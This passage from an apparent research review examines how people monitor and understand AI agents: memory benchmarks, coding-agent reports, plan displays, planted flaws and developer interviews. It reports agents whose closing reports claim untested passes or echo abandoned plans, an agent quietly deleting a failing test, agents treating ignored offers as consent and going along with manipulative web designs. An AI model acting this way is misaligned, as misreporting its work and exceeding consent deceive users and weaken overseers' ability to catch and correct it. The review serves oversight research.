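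A roadblock has a known starting time and a known solution, which makes it more informative than an ordinary mistake. But the researchers scored each one only by whether the team overcame it. A team whose photographer notices the wrong distance and tells the navigator, who ignores the message, gets the same failing score as a team that notices nothing. The experimenter could record who noticed the problem, whom they told and who acted. Scoring these separately would also help with Billings's objection that the measure is circular, since a team that overcomes more obstacles will tend to perform better almost by definition.

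The group also analysed the rhythm of the messages. They recorded whether each team member sent anything in each minute and calculated how regularly the pattern repeated. Teams with the synthetic pilot were rigid, those with an untrained human were erratic, and the best teams were in between. Much of the regularity in the synthetic-pilot teams came from stretches when all three members were silent. Grimm, Demir and colleagues used entropy for a similar purpose in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, and it was higher when a team was reorganising itself. These measures can be taken without interrupting anyone, but they don't capture the content of the messages.

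### Reading the agent's side

Comparing a human's picture with an agent's requires a way to read the agent's. This is fairly easy with the ACT-R pilot, because one of its components stores a representation of the current situation that its language and action components both use. An experimenter could pause the mission, look up the next target in that representation and ask the navigator what the next target is.

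However, a stored value isn't necessarily part of the agent's picture. A supply robot may log the temperature without its planner ever using it. Changing the logged temperature and rerunning the simulation, as with the rover's battery, would show whether the robot acts on it.

Language-model agents have no such labelled component, so researchers test them through their behaviour. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal agents, which handle tasks such as managing email and calendars, can tell what the user has agreed to. Suppose an agent offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. In one version of the conversation the user accepts, and in another the user ignores the offer. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

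This draws on research into how people in conversation establish common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* argues that people rely on common ground to predict one another. A user who ignored the offer expects the agent to ask, and will be surprised if it doesn't.

The benchmark has 160 scenarios. An agent gets credit for a pair of conversations only if it responds correctly in both, so it can't score well by always declining the pitch or always asking. The researchers tested four models with several memory systems, and the highest score was 0.23. An agent that chose at random between acting and asking would average 0.25, so the best score alone is not evidence that the agent could tell the conversations apart. All four models were small and inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better.

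Giving the models more information did not reliably improve their scores. With the whole conversation available, they scored between 0.03 and 0.14, and they had access to the evidence they needed in 71 per cent of their errors. They were also more likely to take an action that they had proposed and the user had ignored than one that nobody had proposed. Telling them which proposals the user had accepted helped much more. One model scored 0.73 with this information and its reasoning mode switched on, compared with 0.07 when it had only the proposals.

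The researchers also examined the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 per cent of the time. These records are wrong, because the user never agreed to the proposals, and the user may not discover the error until the agent acts.

The benchmark compares agents with scripted conversations, so it measures whether the agent is right, not whether it agrees with a real user. Real users may forget what they accepted, or accept things without saying so. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41 per cent of the assistant's proposals only implicitly. To measure shared awareness, an experimenter would have to ask the user what the agent may do, then compare the answer with the conversation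 and the agent's behaviour.

### When the agent answers for itself

Asking the agent the same 20 questions as the user would be much simpler. Whether its answers would describe its "awareness" depends partly on how the word is defined. Endsley and Jones hold that situation awareness exists only in human minds, while Stanton's theory allows machines to have it. *Navigating Team Cognition* (Carraway, Chang and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers still disagree. For measurement, it is enough to define the agent's picture as the information that guides its actions, but a language model's answers might not reflect that information.

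Suppose a user asks the agent whether they had agreed that it could decline sales pitches. The agent searches the conversation and correctly answers no. A minute later a pitch arrives, and the agent declines it anyway. Its answer didn't describe what it was acting on. The question made the agent look up something it would otherwise have ignored, much as Sarter and Woods's questions prompted some pilots to correct their takeoff procedure.

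An experimenter can avoid influencing the agent by saving its state and questioning a copy, which is impossible with a person. But the copy can still reread the whole conversation before it answers, so it is more like an operator who can still see the display than one answering a freeze probe.

An experimenter can test whether the agent's answers reflect what it acts on by changing a fact and checking whether its answers and actions change together. For example, if the user accepts an offer in one copy of a conversation and ignores it in another, the agent should describe the agreement differently and act differently in the two copies. If only its description changes, the experimenter should score its actions rather than its answers.

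The choice could alter the result of the 20-question example. Suppose the robot gave 16 correct answers when asked, but on three of those questions it acts on information that differs from its answer. If the soldier also got those three right, scoring the robot on what it acts on lowers shared correct awareness from 0.60 (12 of 20) to 0.45 (9 of 20).

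## Experiments on showing users a language-model agent's plans and reasoning

Most people who delegate work to a language-model agent read what its interface shows them rather than questioning it as an experimenter would. Products differ a good deal in how much they show. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) describe the range. The code editor Cursor works almost silently and gives details on request. Manus narrates every step, and the search service Perplexity previews its steps but doesn't show their intermediate results.

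Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, lets the user read and edit a plan before the agent starts. While the agent works, a trace lists each action with the agent's stated reason and summarizes groups of actions. A live view of the browser and a series of screenshots appear next to the trace. The plan and actions belong to Level 1 of the SAT model and the stated reasons to Level 2. The interface provides little Level 3 information, because the plan describes what the agent intends to do but not how likely the plan is to work.

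When the work is finished, many users read only the agent's closing report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with logs of coding agents' actions in 5,115 sessions with real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9 per cent of the actions. This figure understates how much the reports cover, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. For example, "I rewrote the login page" would be matched to one action even if the rewrite took twenty edits.

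Some of the claims were also wrong. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had never run them. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. In Pew's terms, a user who relies on the report alone has low attainable awareness, however carefully they read it.

Changing these displays could affect how well people understand the agent, how much they trust it and how often they catch its mistakes. The RoboLeader experiments showed that one of these can rise while another falls.

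### Checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect what the person and the agent achieved together:

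| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. The researchers marked generously, accepting three incomplete recipe lists that the agent had compiled in a reasonable way.

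The mistakes were easy to overlook. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log recorded three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants, and the three who noticed still didn't get the right answer. The ten failures out of twelve therefore include both people who missed a mistake and people who saw one but couldn't fix it, as the roadblock scores did for the drone teams.

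Whether an answer was correct sometimes depended on what the user wanted. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this differently, for example by using the average price or the highest. An experimenter can't write an answer key for "Is this correct?" until the user has settled such questions.

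Many participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. One realised that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but did nothing about it, deciding, "I'm just gonna trust it."

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which also began with a study of 12 people, reports that users were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight. Its follow-up experiment, with 36 people, distinguishes agents that fail visibly from agents whose output is silently flawed. The distinction is useful because an error message gives people a reason to open the trace, while a silent flaw such as an estimated ticket price does not.

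### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with ticks for those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made, for example that a family buying museum memberships would not bring guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct:

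| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 391 | 390 | 525 |

The specification looks best, but each display had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may just have been easier to find. The gap between 39 and 65 per cent is also only 6 judgements out of 23.

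When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable because it had visited a sensible website or followed logical steps. A summary of steps encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent looked for the youth price but omit that it never found one.

For the last study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement or assumption brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and averages:

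| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), their overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), and they were more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85). The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, since people caught exactly as many wrong answers as before.

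The change in confidence is more worrying when right and wrong answers are considered separately than when they are averaged together. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. This difference disappeared with the new display. Users who double-check only the answers they feel unsure about would therefore have caught some of the missed errors with the ordinary trace, but with the new display their confidence would have been little help in deciding which answers to check.

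The ticks may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident".

The list of assumptions did help some participants. One learned from it that the agent had chosen the most common of several dog breeds, and said that finding such assumptions in the ordinary trace took a lot of reading.

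The study measured error detection and confidence, but not understanding. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Someone who catches an error this way knows that the answer is wrong but may not know where the agent went wrong.

### What twelve people can show

The researchers acknowledge that their last study had limited statistical power. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have reduced accuracy moderately or improved it greatly. The interval for faster error finding also includes zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero, and this was one of several comparisons of confidence. This interval was also calculated as if separate groups of people had missed the errors with each display, although the same 12 people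 missed all of them.

A study in which 12 people each use both displays would have about a 27 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, by the same calculation applied earlier to the 34 navigators. The effect would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the chance to reach 80 per cent. The finding of "no meaningful effect on accuracy" is therefore evidence only against a very large effect.

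Small studies are better at discovering problems than at measuring how common they are. If a display misleads one user in five, the chance that it misleads at least one of 12 participants is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent. Several participants said they accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable, which is a useful finding. But 12 employees of a technology firm can't show how often this happens among other users.

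### Editing plans and approving steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people, enough to detect moderate effects. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model even then, and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. It wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. One group of participants could edit the plan, a second checked each action and could correct it, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

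The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the table, the trust figures and the "without user" results come from the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions. The last column comes from the 60 who could do both.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without user | Correct result with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
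| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones (86 and 87 per cent). The clearest case is the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. A tutorial had covered this rule, so the people who trusted the plan had either forgotten it or failed to apply it, much like the pilots who had inert knowledge about their throttles.

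He and colleagues expected that letting users edit the plan would make their trust better match its quality, but it didn't. Checking each action also didn't make users better at judging whether the final result was correct. The researchers conclude that plausible plans can mislead users.

That conclusion is probably right, but the scoring of trust in plans complicates it. People were asked about the outcome, but their answers were scored against the quality of the plan. They therefore lost a mark for trusting the credit card plan, even though the agent usually made the payment correctly, and gained one for trusting the Japan plan, even though the agent nearly always got the trip wrong.

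Editing improved the currency plan but made all three sound plans slightly worse on average. Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan, for which the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, checking the actions raised the proportion of correct trips from 6 to 23 per cent.

Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions increased effort. Participants' general ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Neither did their ratings of how understandable and predictable the agent was, which were the closest the study came to measuring understanding.

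Plans may do more to prevent mistakes than to help people correct them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how work was delegated and how closely the user was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not equally improve people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible.

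This could still be a worthwhile benefit. If using a plan cuts problematic actions from 40 to 20, and users stop half of them in either case, then 10 get through instead of 20, although users are no better at catching them. A study that reported only the proportion caught would miss this improvement.

Whether people intervened also depended on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. This may be why checking each action helped with the trip to Japan, where users saw a specific itinerary. The list of assumptions in the Magentic-UI study did something similar for the dog breeds. Both displays drew users' attention to a choice they could judge, whereas an orderly list of steps mostly gives them a reason to approve.

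### Progress messages

Some of the clearest evidence that a display can raise trust comes from an experiment by Kirmayr and colleagues that had no planted mistakes. In it, 45 people used a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, plan a route there and add a charging stop if the battery would drop below 10 per cent. One version acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it had the answer, while the other announced its planned steps and their results as it worked.

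Both versions finished at the same time, after 26 or 45 seconds depending on the task, but people rated the version with updates as much faster (an effect of 1.01 standard deviations). They also trusted it more (0.38), had a better overall experience (0.54) and reported a slightly lower task load (−0.26).

*Effects of Intermediate Feedback from Agentic LLM In-Car Assistants During Multi-Step Processing* (2026), a fuller copy of the same paper, explains that the assistant followed a script with fixed answers and timings. The questionnaires covered speed, task load, experience and trust. The researchers didn't ask people what the assistant had done or why, so the study doesn't show whether people understood the assistant better when their trust rose.

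People may have trusted the assistant more because the updates let them follow what it was doing, or only because the updates reassured them that it was still working. The silent version left them waiting up to 33 seconds for an answer. A version that gave only minimal signals, such as "working on it", would have helped to show whether the content of the updates mattered. The researchers considered adding one but left it out because earlier studies had shown that such signals make a system seem faster.

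The researchers had expected the updates to increase task load. One possible reason it decreased instead is that the silent version delivered everything in one long message at the end, including the address, the charging stop and the journey time. Shorter messages spread over the wait may be easier to take in, especially for someone who is also steering.

In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. To provide it, the assistant would have to recognise those requests, and it may fail to do so when it has misunderstood the user.

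### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

Following an agent closely can also distract people from the page it is working on. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with 16 kinds of dark pattern, designs that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In one example, an agent told to subscribe to a content creator also agreed to personalised advertising because it wrongly concluded that subscribing required this.

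Tang and colleagues compared an agent alone, people alone, and people supervising the agent. Supervisors could watch the agent, take over and hand control back. Supervision helped in avoiding manipulative designs, though some still worked. It also increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention (attentional tunnelling). A supervisor checking whether the agent has found the right creator may not look at an advertising box, even if they would have spotted it when filling in the form alone.

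This comparison can't isolate the effect of what the supervisors saw, because they also gained the power to intervene. An earlier phase of the study gives some reason to think that showing an agent's reasoning would help. In that phase, the researchers had some agents write down a reason before each action. Agents sometimes mentioned the manipulation in their reasoning and still went along with it to finish the task. A supervisor who read that reasoning in time would have had a clear warning.

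*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether readers can work out how one step of the reasoning led to another, which is harder than noticing a warning in the text. It therefore comes closer to measuring understanding than the experiments on trust do. It determines the correct answers by intervening on individual steps to find out which ones influence later steps. As the title indicates, readers tend to see the wrong story in the text.

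Suppose an agent writes that the advertising box is already ticked, and three lines later that the subscription requires consent. Most readers would assume that the first remark led to the second. If an experimenter removes the first remark and the agent still writes the second, those readers have probably misunderstood the agent's reasoning, even though they read every word correctly.

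## Tests of what users know after a coding agent has worked for them

A coding agent leaves behind finished code and a trace, and a user can know a lot about one and little about the other. Suppose an agent writes a billing program for a gym that mistakenly ignores refunds. Dana has knowledge of the agent's product. She has read the finished code and spotted the mistake, but she doesn't know that the agent deleted a failing test or that it is about to edit the membership records. Eli has agent awareness. He has followed every step and could say what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, but he hasn't noticed that the program ignores refunds.

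Dana's knowledge is easier to test, because the finished file supplies the answer key and nobody has to interrupt the agent.

### Questions about one's own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a small web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and let the student accept or reject its changes. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets.

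Students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Because each student's code was different, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.2, to help write a separate test for each student.

Half of the questions tested recall. For these, the researchers drew the correct answers at random from parts of the code the student had needed to change, and the language model invented the wrong options. The other half tested reasoning. For these, the researchers wrote templates, and the language model filled in names and snippets from the student's code. One template asked what would happen if someone changed only the label that the program uses to find the game's status line. The correct answer was that the status line would never update.

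This is a sensible way to use a language model, because the correct answers came from the student's file or the researchers' templates. The main risk is that an invented option is accidentally correct, or so implausible that anyone could reject it. When the researchers checked the recall questions, between 94 and 100 per cent passed, depending on the type of question and the group. To test whether the answers could be guessed, they gave two students 12 recall questions about code the students had never seen. The students answered 38 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so the wording didn't seem to give the answers away. With only two students, the test could detect only fairly obvious clues.

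The agent users scored much lower overall, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002). The average scores for each type of question were as follows:

| Three questions of each type | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| What is this snippet for? | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 0.74 | 0.75 |

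The agent users did barely better than chance at recognising their own code. But the two snippets did the same thing, so the question tests memory for how the code was written rather than what it does. Agent users also had more to remember, since their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the other group.

The question about a snippet's purpose didn't always require knowledge of the student's own program, though it seems closer to a test of understanding. One version showed a CSS rule and asked how its selector determines which parts of the page the rule affects. Anyone who knows CSS could answer that about a website they had never seen. Chatbot users had just spent up to 50 minutes practising this kind of syntax, so some of their advantage may have come from better general knowledge of web programming.

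The two groups did equally well on the questions about changes, which come closest to asking for a prediction. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. Given the standard errors, the true gap could be nearly 0.2 in either direction, so this isn't good evidence that the groups were equal. The students were also predicting the website's behavior rather than the agent's.

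Chatbot users also finished less of the game, and the test left out reasoning questions about any requirement a student hadn't attempted. Their questions may therefore have been mainly about the parts they found easier. When the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the first website, the gap in comprehension changed little, and the agent users still scored significantly lower.

A working website was also a poor sign that an agent user understood it. Among chatbot users, those who did better on an earlier web-programming quiz built more accurate websites. Among agent users, nearly everyone's website worked well, so quiz scores didn't predict accuracy, but they did predict comprehension.

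Reviewing the agent's edits may have helped a little. The seven students who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 0.78 on the questions, while the six who sometimes let edits through by sending another prompt averaged 0.62. But the students who accepted changes file by file had also done better on the earlier quiz. They still scored lower than the average chatbot user.

### Extending the code without the agent

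Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own game. Everyone used the chatbot for this, so the students who had used the agent earlier had to work on the code themselves. This task tests whether people can use what they know, and they could read the code as they worked.

The groups did about equally well. On a scale from 0 to 1, agent users scored an estimated 0.038 higher (p = 0.71), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.24. But the agent users had started with better websites, which gave them an advantage under the marking scheme. For example, a student whose original game never placed any symbols automatically lost the marks for colouring them. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the first website, agent users had the lower estimated score.

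The researchers also fitted a statistical model that splits the difference between the groups into three parts:

0.177 − 0.204 + 0.065 = 0.038

Agent users gained 0.177 from starting with a more accurate website and lost 0.204 from understanding it less well. Neither factor explains the remaining difference of 0.065, which wasn't significant. On this account, using the agent left people less able to build on the website because they understood it less well.

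That is plausible, but the experiment can't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants, not how well each student understood the code. A patient student might answer more questions correctly and also do better at the extension, without the understanding having caused the success. The model adjusts for the score on a 12-question quiz, but that score can't capture every relevant difference between students.

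### Answering with the project open

People who work with code can usually look things up, so a test that hides the code may underestimate what they could find out. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 developers after they had used a coding agent to make three successive changes to an existing project. Half had a chat window and a live diagram of the project's parts, and the others had only the chat. During the test, they could inspect everything on their screens but couldn't ask the agent anything.

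All 48 attempts at the tasks had passed their automated tests. Yet the median score on the main comprehension measure, which covered the features the agent had just built for the developers, was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it. Users can evidently know little about a product even when it works and they can read it. But the study had no group that wrote the code by hand, so the low scores could be due to hard questions or the time limit of about 20 minutes rather than the use of an agent.

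Both groups earned 44 points on these questions, but they may have known different things. The diagram group earned 37 points for explaining how parts of the project fit together and 7 for finding exact locations in the code. The other group earned 27 and 17. With eight people per group, this difference is only suggestive.

Open and closed tests are useful for different decisions. A closed test is more relevant to a user who has ten seconds to approve a command, because they must rely mostly on what they already know. A reviewer who has an afternoon needs to be able to find the answer, which is what Chou and colleagues measured.

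### Planted flaws and three kinds of oversight

A user who answers questions about the code well may still miss a mistake in it. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew some Python each used an agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed the checks that participants had to pass before moving on, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent flaw. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

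The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked the agent's work. Participants rated their thoroughness and their confidence that the solution met the requirements.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running their own tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they fix the planted flaw.

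One silent flaw, much like the one in Dana's billing program, was that the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws with usable results, or 39 per cent. The researchers traced how far people got with each one:

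| Step reached | Silent flaws, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two without going through all these steps. The biggest drop was between checking something and checking something relevant. For example, some participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for. In five cases, participants had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. A measure of behavioural oversight that counted only whether participants did extra checks would have passed 65 of the 71 cases.

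The table also shows why fixing a flaw is an imperfect measure of knowing about it. In four cases, people recognised the flaw but failed to fix it. Someone could also fix a flaw they never noticed by asking the agent to check and correct its own work.

We can't infer from the 39 per cent rate how often programmers miss such flaws in ordinary work. The rate varied from 1 in 12 on a task about overlapping class times to 9 in 12 on the billing task, so a different choice of flaws would have produced a different average. It also rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions and some had become suspicious. Participants did extra checks about as often as before but recognised the flaw more often. The 28 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how people behave when nobody has just shown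 them their mistakes.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a flaw. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the flaw and 3.49 when they didn't. This may be because people can remember whether they ran extra tests, but can't judge whether the code is correct without knowing about the flaw they missed. Thoroughness ratings were most useful when compared with other ratings from the same person. Someone who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones.

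Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. Overall, they moved their gaze less often during tasks in which they fixed the flaw, with about 147 fixations per minute compared with 167. But the 16 people who fixed one silent flaw and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. Gaze was therefore not a reliable sign of effective oversight. Time was a better one, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 where they didn't, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it.

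These gaze measures describe how the eyes moved, not whether they landed on, for example, the line that handled refunds.

A planted flaw can therefore test whether a person catches a particular mistake, and detailed records of their actions can show roughly where the checking failed. The flaw is a much weaker test of agent awareness, because Dana could catch the refund mistake by testing the finished program even if she had been away while the agent wrote it.

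### Rating one's awareness of several agents

People who run several coding agents at once have more to keep track of, and researchers have asked them about the agents directly. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, tested a tool that helps a developer plan work for several agents and shows their status on a dashboard. Sixteen developers spent up to 20 minutes on a set of six coding tasks with the tool, and the same on another set without it. After each session they rated statements from 1 to 7:

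| Statement | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| "At any moment, I knew what each agent was working on" | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| I noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed my input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| I felt in control of what the agents were doing | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| When I intervened, it successfully redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

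The improvements in noticing events and following overall progress were large and statistically significant. The improvement on the first statement was smaller and narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.057). The last two ratings didn't change significantly. This pattern makes sense if the dashboard mostly showed people that an agent had stopped, and showed less about what it had been doing or how to correct it.

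Unlike the questions about the web game, the first statement is about the agents themselves. But a developer's agreement with it doesn't show that it is true. A developer may believe that one agent is fixing the login page when it finished that ten minutes ago and is now rewriting the payment page. That developer will agree with the statement as readily as someone who is right. Developers also have to give a single judgement about "any moment" in a session of up to 20 minutes, so one who lost track for five minutes has to decide how much that matters.

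Long and colleagues already had much of what they needed for a stricter test. Their tool logged each agent's activity, and they compared screen recordings with the code to verify which tasks people had completed. They could have used freeze probes to ask developers what each agent was working on, then checked the answers against the logs. The ratings do show that developers *felt* better informed.

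Self-ratings can be informative. In the web-game study, students' ratings of how well they understood their code correlated at about 0.58 with their scores on the questions. Students who had let the agent write everything presumably knew that they hadn't read much of it. The correlation combines both groups, so it may partly reflect the difference between them. Developers who supervise several agents may likewise know which ones they haven't checked for a while, but they are less likely to know when an agent they did check has since moved on to something else.

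Researchers can ask people checkable questions about an agent's actions after its work is over. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered questions about recorded runs, including why an agent had failed. They were 95 per cent accurate with a trace diagram and 76 per cent accurate with ordinary logs, but they hadn't supervised the agents themselves. To test whether a supervisor can predict what an agent will do next, an experimenter has to ask while the agent is still working.

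## Interviews, usability sessions and incident reports on delegated work

An experimenter can question a supervisor while an agent is working only if the supervisor is there. In most experiments, people stayed with the agent because the researchers asked them to. People who delegate their own work don't have to watch the agent, and developers report that they rarely do.

### What developers check, by their own account

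Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used coding agents every day. They described four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | Example | A difficulty developers described |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | List things the agent must never delete | The agent sometimes ignores instructions |
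| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent and split the work into small tasks | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs |
| Monitoring during the work | Read the action log and stop the agent if necessary | An agent corrected midway may not get back on track |
| Later review | Read the changed code or run tests | Each correction may change other code, which then needs another review |

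The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so these categories partly reflect the questions. But the developers themselves said they rarely monitored agents, and most never sought out an agent's reasoning. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers rarely monitored agents because the tasks they delegated were small and quickly finished. If so, a developer who failed a freeze probe halfway through a two-minute task might still be supervising well, because they would check the code at the end. The same failure would be more serious if the agent could delete a database before that check. To interpret the score, an experimenter has to know what the agent could do before the developer next looked.

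In the later review, several developers also took the shortcut of treating the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky, and comparing the plan with the agent's closing report may not help, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents had strayed from their plans, the more their reports resembled those plans.

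Some developers relied on passing tests, skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". Another developer read every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. Both would say they review every line, but the second could probably answer many more questions about the code.

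Some users need to know how an agent worked even when its output looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team examines the agents' outputs, traces and logs afterwards instead of watching them continuously. Sometimes it finds that an agent took a shortcut or used misaligned data to get its result. A biologist who didn't know this might publish a result they couldn't defend. But the team looks for such faults and designs its tasks to reveal them, so it probably checks more thoroughly than a biologist with a deadline would.

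Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the interviewers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The developers all described their habits from memory, so, like the process-control operators whom Rouse and Morris mention, they may not work the way they say they do.

### Watching, waiting and coming back

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched developers at work instead of relying only on their descriptions of it. Nineteen developers shared their screens and thought aloud for about 40 minutes while using their usual agents on a task of their own. Each then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agents.

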